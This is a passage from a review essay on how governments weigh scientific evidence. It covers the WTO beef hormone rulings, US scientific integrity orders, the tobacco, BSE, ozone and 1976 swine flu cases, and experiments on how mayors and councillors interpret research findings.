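The United States and Canada complained to the WTO, and a panel ruled against the ban in 1997. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the result in 1998 but rejected much of the panel's reasoning. It held that a risk assessment does not need to put a number on the risk, that a government may rely on a minority of qualified scientists, and that it may consider how people misuse a product in practice. The Europeans still lost because their evidence was too general. Reports by the International Agency for Research on Cancer showed that these hormones could cause cancer,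 but did not examine residues in the meat of treated cattle. European officials also had not submitted a proper assessment of misuse.

The toxicologist George Lucier, an adviser to the panel, estimated that 110,000 of every million women would develop breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens. In a population with 150 million women, that would mean 150 cases over their lifetimes, which a cautious government might consider enough to justify a ban. The Appellate Body gave the estimate little weight because it did not come from studies of hormone residues in meat.

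The European Union kept the ban, and in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European exports a year. The Union commissioned 17 studies. Its scientific committee concluded that oestradiol could both start and promote cancer, and that there was too little evidence to estimate the risk from the other five hormones. The committee also challenged the American 1 per cent rule. Newer tests suggested that young boys produced much less oestradiol than regulators had assumed, so 1 per cent of their production would be much less too. In 2003 the Union made the ban on oestradiol permanent and the ban on the others provisional.

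A second WTO panel found the new European assessment inadequate in March 2008, and the Appellate Body overturned that finding in October. The panel had tried to decide which scientists were right. The Appellate Body said the panel should have asked whether the assessment was coherently reasoned and supported by respected scientists. It also objected that two of the panel's advisers had worked on the United Nations committee's assessments, which the Europeans were disputing. But it could not decide from the existing record whether the ban was legal. From 2009 the parties settled the trade dispute with a quota for hormone-free beef, and the ban remained.

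American regulators, European officials and WTO judges used the studies to answer different questions. The Americans asked whether properly used hormones would add a harmful amount to what the body already makes. The Europeans asked whether anyone could rule out harm from a known carcinogen under real farming conditions. In 1998 the Appellate Body asked whether the European evidence addressed the specific risk the ban was meant to prevent. Further studies of beef could not have resolved the disagreement that led to the opposite rulings of 2008, which was about how far judges should defer to a government's scientists.

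### Changing federal rules in the United States

Trade judges can review a country's evidence only after someone complains, but domestic rules affect it much earlier. In January 2019 President Trump signed the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act (the Evidence Act), which followed a bipartisan commission's report. It requires large federal agencies to appoint an evaluation officer and a chief data officer, and to publish plans listing the policy questions they intend to study. The act mainly covers producing evidence and sharing data. It sets no standard for how strong evidence must be before an agency regulates, and it does not require agencies to follow their findings.

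In January 2021 President Biden issued a memorandum on scientific integrity and evidence-based policymaking. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) quotes its commitment to decisions "guided by the best available science and data". The memorandum told agencies to adopt policies protecting scientific work from political interference, and to appoint officials to oversee them. The second Trump administration withdrew it and, in May 2025, issued Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". Tran and colleagues see a common logic in the two documents, since both make evidence the foundation of policy. However, Trump's order puts political appointees in charge of enforcing scientific standards, whereas Biden's memorandum was meant to protect government scientists from such appointees.

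The order sets nine tests. Science must be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative and interdisciplinary, sceptical of its own findings and assumptions, and structured so that evidence could prove a hypothesis false. It must also undergo unbiased peer review, accept negative results and be free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings, as far as the law allows. They should not rely on highly unlikely and "overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. A senior appointee in each agency oversees complaints about violations, which can lead to corrections and discipline. The passage on precaution goes beyond research methods because it directs agencies to worry more about regulating a harmless activity than about failing to regulate a harmful one. This settles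 part of the question of inductive risk in advance.

Defenders of the order point to real failures. In a 2016 survey by the journal *Nature*, more than 70 per cent of 1,576 researchers said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure may be too high. But when the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, only 36 per cent of the repeats produced a statistically significant result, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. The order cites federal limits on lobster fishing meant to protect right whales. The fisheries service had used worst-case assumptions that it conceded were very likely wrong, and an appeals court rejected that approach in 2023. Publishing data and assumptions would make such problems easier to find.

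Critics mostly accept the nine principles but object to who enforces them. Brian Nosek, who led the psychology project, joined other scientists in a *Guardian* article in May 2025 warning that the order would let political appointees decide which science counted. The principles are broad enough that an unsympathetic official could fault almost any study on at least one. The Harvard Six Cities study, for example, followed 8,111 American adults for well over a decade and linked polluted air to earlier death. It would be hard to repeat, and the researchers had promised to keep the participants' records confidential. An independent team given access to the data confirmed the main results in 2000. Discounting the study because its records were private would therefore have meant discounting good evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule giving less weight to such studies in January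 2021, and a federal court struck it down within weeks.

The White House science office issued guidance on the order in June 2025, and that summer agencies published plans for carrying it out. In August another executive order directed agencies to have senior appointees review research grants, and called for applicants to commit to following the administration's gold-standard policies. The standard therefore affects which studies get public money as well as which ones agencies cite.

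The administration has been less strict with some of its own claims. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. A health department spokesman described the change as gold-standard science. But a study can only rule out effects above a certain size. A study of 657,461 Danish children, published by Hviid and colleagues in 2019, could rule out an increase in autism of more than about 2 per cent after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but not an increase of 1 per cent. By the website's reasoning, nobody could ever say that any vaccine does not cause autism, and the same department would need a much weaker standard to approve any drug as safe.

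### Whether the concept predicts anything

Close comparison is good at showing how a rule produces its effects. In the beef dispute, for example, the written record shows that the Appellate Body rejected general studies of cancer and that the European Union then paid for research on residues. A statistical comparison of many countries would probably miss that sequence.

It is much harder to show that a knowledge regime has an independent effect on policy. The United States differs from Denmark in its private funding of research, but also in its party system, labour market, courts and size. With only four countries to compare, any of these could explain a difference in policy. Campbell and Pedersen argue that the surrounding political economy heavily influences the regime, and Davis complains in Politische Studien that, after 424 pages, the conclusion is fairly conventional: systems of advice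 follow the structure of the state. If knowledge regimes only reflect a country's state and economy, studying them would add little to what we could already learn about its policies from the state and economy themselves.

The interviews cannot settle this, because they mostly record what research organisations said about themselves. Campbell and Pedersen acknowledge that it is very hard to tell which organisations influenced policy. They also compared texts, but *Policy ideas through the prism of knowledge regimes and framing* points out that their sample was small, so it is unclear whether the results apply more widely.

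Jasanoff makes a bolder claim, that public responses to biotechnology come from coherent political cultures and do not vary unpredictably from issue to issue. Later events show that party politics also matters and can change parts of a knowledge regime quickly. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion after new appointments had given it a larger conservative majority, although American habits of testing knowledge had not obviously changed. The federal rules on evidence likewise changed with the presidency in 2021 and 2025, while most of the country's universities, think tanks and courts stayed the same.

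Broader comparisons also suggest that national styles are not fixed. David Vogel, in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), found that American rules on health, safety and environmental risks were generally stricter than European ones until about 1990, and that the order then reversed. A lasting national culture cannot by itself explain a reversal. Vogel attributes it to public pressure, the preferences of those in power, and changes in the criteria for assessing risk. Those criteria are part of a knowledge regime in the broad sense. Hammitt and colleagues (2005) drew a random sample of 100 from a list of 2,878 risks and found little overall difference between American and European precaution from 1970 to 2004. Researchers who choose famous disputes, such as the one over hormones in beef, are likely to find larger differences than those who sample at random.

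Campbell and Pedersen (2008) introduced the concept in *Knowledge regimes and comparative political economy*, hoping it would help explain differences in national economic performance. Their later theory, which predicts reform when people believe that their regime has stopped being useful, is difficult to refute. If no reform follows a crisis, a defender can say that too few people saw the problem, and a failed reform is also consistent with the theory. To make the theory testable, researchers would have to measure dissatisfaction before they knew whether reform followed.

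The concept is mostly descriptive when applied to whole countries, but particular rules of proof allow firmer predictions. After the 1998 beef ruling, a lawyer could have predicted that a government defending a food ban with only general evidence of a hazard would lose. If American agencies apply the order's transparency test strictly, they should cite fewer studies that depend on confidential medical records, even when independent teams have confirmed the results. Researchers could check this by counting such citations before and after May 2025, and by comparing agencies that applied the order strictly with those that did not.

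## The historical record: tobacco, BSE, ozone and swine flu

Historical cases let researchers follow one body of evidence from the first studies to the eventual policy, often using papers that were private at the time. Four cases come up repeatedly in arguments about how much proof a government should demand. Governments acted late against two real dangers, smoking and bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). They restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer while scientists still disagreed on important questions, and later evidence supported the restrictions. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that did not occur.

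### Tobacco

Historians often credit Isaac Adler with first formally suggesting a link between cigarettes and lung cancer, in 1912, according to *Maintaining momentum*, a history of the disease in the United States. In *Medicine and the Public*, the historian Virginia Berridge describes a 1947 study by Sir Ernest Kennaway that used death records to link lung cancer to cigarettes. The study had little influence because many doctors did not yet see correlations as a legitimate way to explain a disease. Some of the early delay in accepting the link therefore came from how medicine ranked evidence, before the tobacco industry had organised any campaign.

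Two studies published in 1950 were harder to dismiss. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who did not. Only 2 of the men with cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others, which makes the odds of lung cancer about 14 times higher for smokers. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found a similar pattern in American hospitals. Both studies asked about smoking after the men had fallen ill, so those with cancer might have remembered it differently from the others. To avoid this problem, Doll and Hill asked British doctors in 1951 about their smoking and then tracked their deaths. In 1954 they reported that lung cancer deaths rose with the amount the doctors smoked.

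Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, objected that some people's genes might dispose them both to smoke and to develop cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a gene causes the whole difference, then the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 5 per cent of non-smokers carried it, at least 45 per cent of smokers would have to, and nobody had found a trait that differed so much between the two groups. Fisher was also a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but Cornfield's reply did not depend on that.

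The companies had chosen their response several years earlier. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, their chief executives met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them that it was better to fund science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In the statement, the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee (1954) promised to put "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" in charge of its research, advised by scientists with no interest in the cigarette business. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from the floor above it in the Empire State Building.

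The US government took another ten years to reach an official judgement. The Surgeon General, Luther Terry, appointed a committee of ten scientists who had not taken public positions on smoking, after letting the tobacco companies object to nominees. No ethical trial could have settled the question, so the committee considered how strong and specific the association between smoking and illness was, whether different studies agreed, whether smoking came before the illness, and whether the association fitted what doctors knew about the disease. In January 1964 the committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Royal College of Physicians in London had reached a similar conclusion in 1962.

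Congress responded in 1965 by requiring cigarette packets to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous", but it temporarily barred regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements. Cigarette commercials stayed on American television until January 1971. In West Germany, the press covered the British and American reports and parliament discussed them, but *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising there, does not treat them as a turning point. Tobacco firms had lobbied the new state since the war and had made their industry part of its economic and trade policy. In 2014 the Surgeon General estimated that smoking, including secondhand smoke, had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report, though nobody knows how many of them faster action would have saved.

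Lawsuits and whistleblowers later exposed what the tobacco companies had known. In 1953 a chemist at R. J. Reynolds concluded in an internal survey that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document showing that companies promoted voluntary agreements they knew were ineffective, partly to avoid binding rules. A settlement in 1998 dissolved the industry's research bodies. In 2006 an American judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that her ruling also barred them from re-creating the research bodies.

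These documents are strong evidence of intent, because executives wrote them for colleagues and did not expect the public to read them. They are weaker evidence of how much the campaign changed policy. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* attributes significant delays to the companies' disinformation. That is plausible, but other things also slowed regulation. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and members of Congress from tobacco-growing states defended the crop. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* also criticises governments, universities and health organisations for taking money for endless research when they should have acted.

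*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is the best-known account of manufactured doubt, a deliberate effort by an interested party to make strong evidence look uncertain. It follows a small group of American scientists who disputed the evidence on several hazards in turn. One of them, the physicist Frederick Seitz, directed a research programme for R. J. Reynolds and later attacked mainstream climate science. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* adopts Oreskes and Conway's view that the tobacco campaign gave other industries methods to copy. Some critics now compare AI companies with tobacco companies.

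Calling for more research is an easy tactic because more research would almost always help. Tobacco companies funded respectable work on other possible causes of cancer, which helped them present the link with smoking as an open question. This is an example of what Parkhurst calls issue bias. Honest sceptics also ask for more research, so an official cannot identify manufactured doubt from the request alone. She can ask what result would change the sceptic's mind and, if that result arrives, see whether it does. Philip Morris did not publicly acknowledge the medical consensus on smoking and lung cancer until 1999.

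### BSE in Britain

British government vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. Within about a year they suspected that cattle were catching it from feed made from the remains of other animals, and in July 1988 the government banned such feed. It also asked a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to assess the danger to people. None of its members specialised in diseases of this kind.

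The working party reported in February 1989 that the risk to humans appeared "remote". The members reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, which had been present in Britain for over two centuries without any sign that it harmed people. They added that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance far more often than the caveat. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. The cat's death was a reason for concern, because it suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie did not.

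Officials often said that there was no evidence that BSE could infect people. This was true, but such diseases take many years to cause symptoms, so the absence of human cases was weak evidence of safety. Suppose an expert in 1989 put the chance that BSE could infect people at 5 per cent. If it could, there might still be a 98 per cent chance that nobody had fallen ill yet, compared with 100 per cent if it could not. The absence of cases should therefore have lowered the estimate only to about 4.9 per cent. The long history of scrapie was better evidence of safety, but only if BSE behaved like scrapie.

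The government did take precautions, and one went further than its advisers had asked. The working party had recommended keeping cattle brains and certain other organs out of baby food. In November 1989 the government banned them from all human food in England and Wales. But a slaughterhouse worker who had repeatedly heard that beef was safe had little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord. Inspectors made unannounced visits in 1995 and found failures at nearly half the slaughterhouses.

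On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain. The government had more than 4 million cattle slaughtered, and officials projected a net cost to the taxpayer of about £3.7 billion by 2002.

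A public inquiry into BSE under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000. The government quoted his findings in a statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2000): ministers had believed the risk was remote, they had been preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist overreaction", and their campaign of reassurance was a mistake. Phillips concluded that the government had not lied. He thought many people in authority understood the risk intellectually but did not take it seriously. "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen," he wrote, as quoted by The Independent. He argued that "uncertainty can justify action" and so recommended precautions whenever a new animal disease might threaten people.

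Unlike the tobacco companies, which had tried to deceive the public, British ministers had mostly reassured themselves, so stricter rules against lying would have done little about BSE. A rule requiring officials who quoted the word "remote" to quote the caveat too might have helped. It could not have saved everyone who died, since the government's advisers thought in 1996 that the first ten patients had probably caught the disease before the 1989 ban. But it would have given slaughterhouses a better reason to obey the ban, and the public less reason to feel betrayed in 1996.

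### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. This ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards intact until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, which then attacks ozone in two steps:

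Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Chemists could test these reactions in a laboratory, but the total loss of ozone depended on many other reactions. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear worldwide decline in ozone. In March 1985, 28 countries agreed in the Vienna Convention to share information and monitor CFCs, and opened the way to negotiations on limits (EARTH Magazine, *Montreal Protocol Signed*). The IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed that the convention included no controls.

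Two months later, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. American satellites had recorded low values too, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, winds or solar activity had caused it. The diplomats negotiating limits on CFCs therefore relied mainly on the general theory of ozone loss, although the hole increased public concern. In September 1987 they agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

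According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, proof that CFCs had helped cause the ozone hole came in March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They had acted on a well-tested mechanism, a serious possible harm, and the knowledge that CFCs already in the air would stay there for decades. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that representatives of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated that view in a letter to senators in early March 1988. Later that month, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

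DuPont could change its position because it had something else to sell. Dialogue Earth reports that the company had identified a leading substitute, HFC-134a, by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, and argues that substitutes made political action easier. But DuPont scaled back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and expanded it again in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Governments that wait for a substitute before regulating may wait a long time, because companies have little reason to develop one unless they expect regulation. Tobacco companies had no comparable alternative to sell, since their customers were addicted to the product.

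The US Environmental Protection Agency put the American cost of the protocol at about $21 billion and its benefits at over $3.5 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths over nearly two centuries. On those figures, even a 1 per cent chance that the theory was right would have passed the action threshold. The benefits depend heavily on how much a government values lives saved in the distant future, but even if they were a tenth as large, a 6 per cent chance that the theory was right would have been enough to make the protocol worth adopting.

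The negotiators also expected to learn more. The protocol requires regular scientific assessments, and governments can tighten its limits without writing a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

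### Swine flu in 1976

In January and February 1976, influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Richard Krause, who had just become director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that about 200 men caught a swine flu virus and that, apart from one or two deaths, the illness was mild. Scientists thought the virus descended from the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, explain that people feared that pandemic could recur because it had been so severe and because there was evidence that pandemics came in cycles.

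An expert committee advising the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, met on 10 March. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then recommended vaccinating the whole population. He wrote of a "strong possibility" of a pandemic, but he and his superior refused to give a numerical probability. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March.

The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned the fullest account of these decisions, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). One participant told Neustadt and Fineberg that the committee's logic fitted into a four-cell table, with a pandemic or none on one side and a programme or none on the other. Public health suffered avoidable harm in only one cell, a pandemic without a programme, so the experts recommended a programme. This is minimax reasoning that assumes acting has no downside, and it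 would justify vaccinating everyone against any pandemic, however unlikely.

The programme ran into several problems. Trials in June showed that children would need different doses. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and Congress passed a liability law in August only after an unrelated outbreak of Legionnaires' disease alarmed its members. Vaccination began in October, although nobody ever found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix. Doctors soon reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and death. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, early data suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme after ten weeks. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases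 among 45 million.

In their concluding chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg criticise how officials structured the decision more than the decision to respond. Sencer had given his superiors two weeks to approve everything at once. Manufacturers had to order eggs quickly to grow enough vaccine by autumn, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject 200 million people. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and started vaccinating after a second outbreak of a size specified in advance.

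Officials had also failed to write down what the plan assumed, including one dose per person, no new liability law and strong public support. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health who sat on the expert committee, had asked Sencer, in effect, what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead, but the committee did not answer. Sencer later said that officials had reviewed the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg reply that the June and July reviews could achieve little because nobody had recorded the assumptions that new evidence might overturn. In July Ford still heard only that a pandemic was possible, which had been his reason for acting in March. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, wrote reviews into their treaty.

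Three of the people involved later defended the programme. Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar argue in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that if the virus had spread, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Edwin Kilbourne, who developed the vaccine strain, argues in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006) that the available science justified vaccinating people immediately rather than stockpiling the vaccine.

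A rough calculation supports part of their case. Suppose an adviser saw a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic like the one in 1957, which killed about 70,000 Americans, and expected vaccination to prevent half the deaths. Vaccinating everyone would then save an expected 3,500 lives. At the rate observed later, it would also cause about 2,000 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, perhaps 100 of them fatal. A programme that turns out badly can therefore still have been a reasonable bet.

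But the calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing. Stockpiling the vaccine would have avoided the 100 deaths if no pandemic came, and saved most of the 3,500 lives if vaccination could start fast enough after a second outbreak. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that their states could have planned the campaign and vaccinated everyone within two months. Kilbourne had reason to doubt this, since much of the vaccine had arrived too late in 1957 and 1968. The criticism is still fair, because anyone could have raised the choice between vaccinating and stockpiling in March 1976 without knowing how the year would end.

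### What remembered cases can show

Unlike most surveys and statistics, archives and inquiries show the order of events, such as whether DuPont changed its position before or after the proof about the ozone hole, and sometimes what people privately believed. Without the tobacco industry's internal papers, its requests for more research might have looked like honest caution. But researchers have those papers mainly because plaintiffs sued. They seldom see the private files of companies that nobody sued, or of campaigners whose warnings came to nothing. Inquiries also rely on witnesses who already know what went wrong and may want to protect their reputations.

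A larger problem is that disasters are more likely to become famous than false alarms. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 early warnings on thin evidence, and 20 prove correct. If historians write about all 20 but only 5 of the false alarms, readers will think such warnings are right 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 2 per cent. Smoking and BSE are in the history books because people died. Historians rarely write about an advisory committee that correctly called a risk remote.

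In a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as needless regulation. They accepted only 4 as genuine false alarms, one of them the 1976 swine flu programme, and classed many of the others as real risks or as still unresolved. This is evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but it does not show how often early warnings are right, because the sample came from published complaints. False alarms are also hard to confirm. If a government bans a harmless chemical, people stop using it, and researchers lose the chance and the motive to show that it was safe.

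Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated the ending they were given as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. A reader of the Southwood report today will notice the caveat first, but in 1989 the comparison with scrapie was a sensible argument and the caveat could have passed for routine scientific caution. DuPont's doubts about ozone also look worse now than they would have in 1984, when the Academy's estimate of the damage had just fallen for the second time. Neustadt and Fineberg admit that their confidence in a better plan owes something to "the hopeful light of hindsight".

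Historians can reduce this bias by judging each decision only on documents written before the outcome, and by asking which other options people discussed at the time. To learn how often early warnings deserve action, researchers would have to list warnings as scientists issue them and follow every one, including those later forgotten. Hammitt and colleagues avoided the bias towards famous cases by drawing a random sample of risks, but they measured how strictly governments regulated the risks and did not check which dangers were real.

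## Experiments and surveys with politicians and officials

Experiments help show what officials would do with different evidence, while archives show only what they did with the evidence they had. Researchers give a finding to some politicians, picked at random, and compare what they then think or do with the responses of those who didn't get it. Hindsight is less of a problem than with archives, because researchers can decide how to judge the result before they know it. Most of these experiments involve local politicians, who are far more numerous than ministers and easier to reach.

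### Telling mayors what works

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) report two experiments they ran in Brazil with a national confederation of municipalities. In the first, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. To measure how much officials valued evidence, the researchers then gave them tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and let them trade some for the result of a randomised trial of such a programme in Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. On average, officials gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more for larger trials, but no more for trials in countries closer to Brazil's income level.

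Officials who saw a result typically moved part of the way towards it:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study result

Here w is the weight an official gives the study. A mayor who expected a gain of 4 points and gave a weight of one half to a trial that found 10 would now expect 7. Officials gave larger studies more weight, though apparently by less than statistical theory recommends. About a quarter did not change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials resisted unwelcome results, but their test for this was imprecise.

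The second experiment measured the effect on policy. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on trials showing that more people pay their taxes when they are sent reminder letters. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked municipal officials whether their town sent such letters. Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 32 per cent did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of an invitation was about 4 points.

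The session had no effect on another common policy, financial incentives for paying on time, which suggests that the information about letters mattered and that the session did not work simply by reminding mayors about tax collection. The researchers could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked equally well.

In Brazil the information came from a trusted partner. García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, varied the source. They told local politicians in Spain about a trial showing that a better Wikipedia page brings a town more tourists, then checked whether the towns' pages improved. The 5,678 municipalities heard about the trial from a think tank or newspaper that shared the local government's politics, from one with opposing politics, from a foreign research institution with no obvious politics,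 or not at all.

Municipalities that received the information from a think tank sharing their politics were over 65 per cent more likely to improve their page than those told nothing, while information from the other side made almost no difference. The neutral institution's estimated effect was about half that of the aligned think tank, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or the aligned think tank's effect. These are relative increases, so how many more municipalities improved their page depends on how many would have done so anyway.

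Politicians opened the information equally often whoever sent it, so the difference arose later. In a follow-up survey experiment, the researchers showed 1,600 local policymakers published evidence that a seemingly beneficial policy did harm. Participants who received it from a politically opposed think tank changed their beliefs less than those who received it from an aligned or neutral one. Editing Wikipedia is not an ideological issue, so the messenger's politics can affect how officials treat even a politically neutral finding.

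### Misreading unwelcome numbers

Other experiments tested motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit what one already believes or wants. Danish local politicians disagree strongly about whether public bodies or private companies should provide services such as schools and elderly care. In November 2014, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues emailed a survey based on this dispute to all 2,445 of the country's city councillors, and 954 took part. They published the results in 2019.

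The councillors saw a table showing the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two fictitious schools and had to choose the better performer. Suppose one school has 168 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, while the other has 300 and 100. The second school has a higher number of satisfied parents only because it is larger. Its satisfaction rate is 75 per cent, against 84 per cent at the first. These headcounts are invented, but the Danish tables used the same two rates.

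About three-quarters of the councillors who saw the schools labelled A and B answered correctly, regardless of their views on privatisation. Others saw the same numbers with the schools labelled public and private, and a parallel experiment used road maintenance instead of schools. With the public and private labels, an estimated 84 to 98 per cent of the politicians whose views best fitted the numbers answered correctly, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views the numbers most contradicted. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

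In a third experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues tested their expectation that more evidence would reduce the bias. Councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation centre using results for one, three or five types of injury. For every type, the better centre succeeded in about 83 per cent of cases and the other in about 75 per cent. When the private centre was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who favoured private provision and those who opposed it grew from 28 percentage points with one type of injury to 50 with five.

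A cautious conclusion from this experiment is that extra evidence failed to help the politicians it contradicted. People sometimes cite it as proof that more evidence makes politicians more biased, but the gap grew mainly because politicians whose views fitted the numbers improved from about 77 to 92 per cent correct, while the others changed little. When the public centre was better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but the increase was not statistically significant.

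The researchers suggest several possible reasons. People facing too many numbers may look for those that match their expectations, or may find a longer table of unwelcome results more uncomfortable and try harder to explain the results away. Some councillors may also have drawn on what they already believed about public and private services. That would often be sensible in real life, but the survey asked them to judge only from the table.

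One might hope that politicians would read more carefully if they had to defend their conclusions. Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan (2020) tested this with 889 Danish councillors, using a similar table about care for the elderly. They told some of the councillors in advance that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who thought the other supplier was better. Members of the public did the same task. The estimated shares of correct answers were:

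| Group | Numbers fit their views | Numbers contradict their views |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no justification | 92% | 57% |
| Politicians, justification required | 98% | 44% |
| Public, no justification | 83% | 32% |
| Public, justification required | 81% | 47% |

Having to justify their answers made politicians more biased but seems to have made the public less biased, although the result for the public was only marginally significant. In a separate experiment, politicians who had to write a justification spent about five seconds longer reading the information, so laziness does not explain their bias. The increase in bias came from councillors who had served at least five years and did not appear among those elected the previous year. When the table contradicted their views, experienced councillors more often based their arguments on other considerations, such as fairness or staff training.

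Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn on the job to defend positions, because voters and opponents punish inconsistency. If so, a law that requires ministers to give reasons for their decisions may improve their arguments without changing many of the decisions. But both Danish studies recruited from the same 2,445 councillors in late 2014, so they do not independently confirm each other.

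### Telling good evidence from bad

Even an unbiased politician could trust an unreliable study. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave less weight to imprecise estimates, mere correlations and surveys of whoever was easiest to reach, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, weak studies persuaded them as much as strong ones did. Politicians who were more professional were no better at judging evidence.

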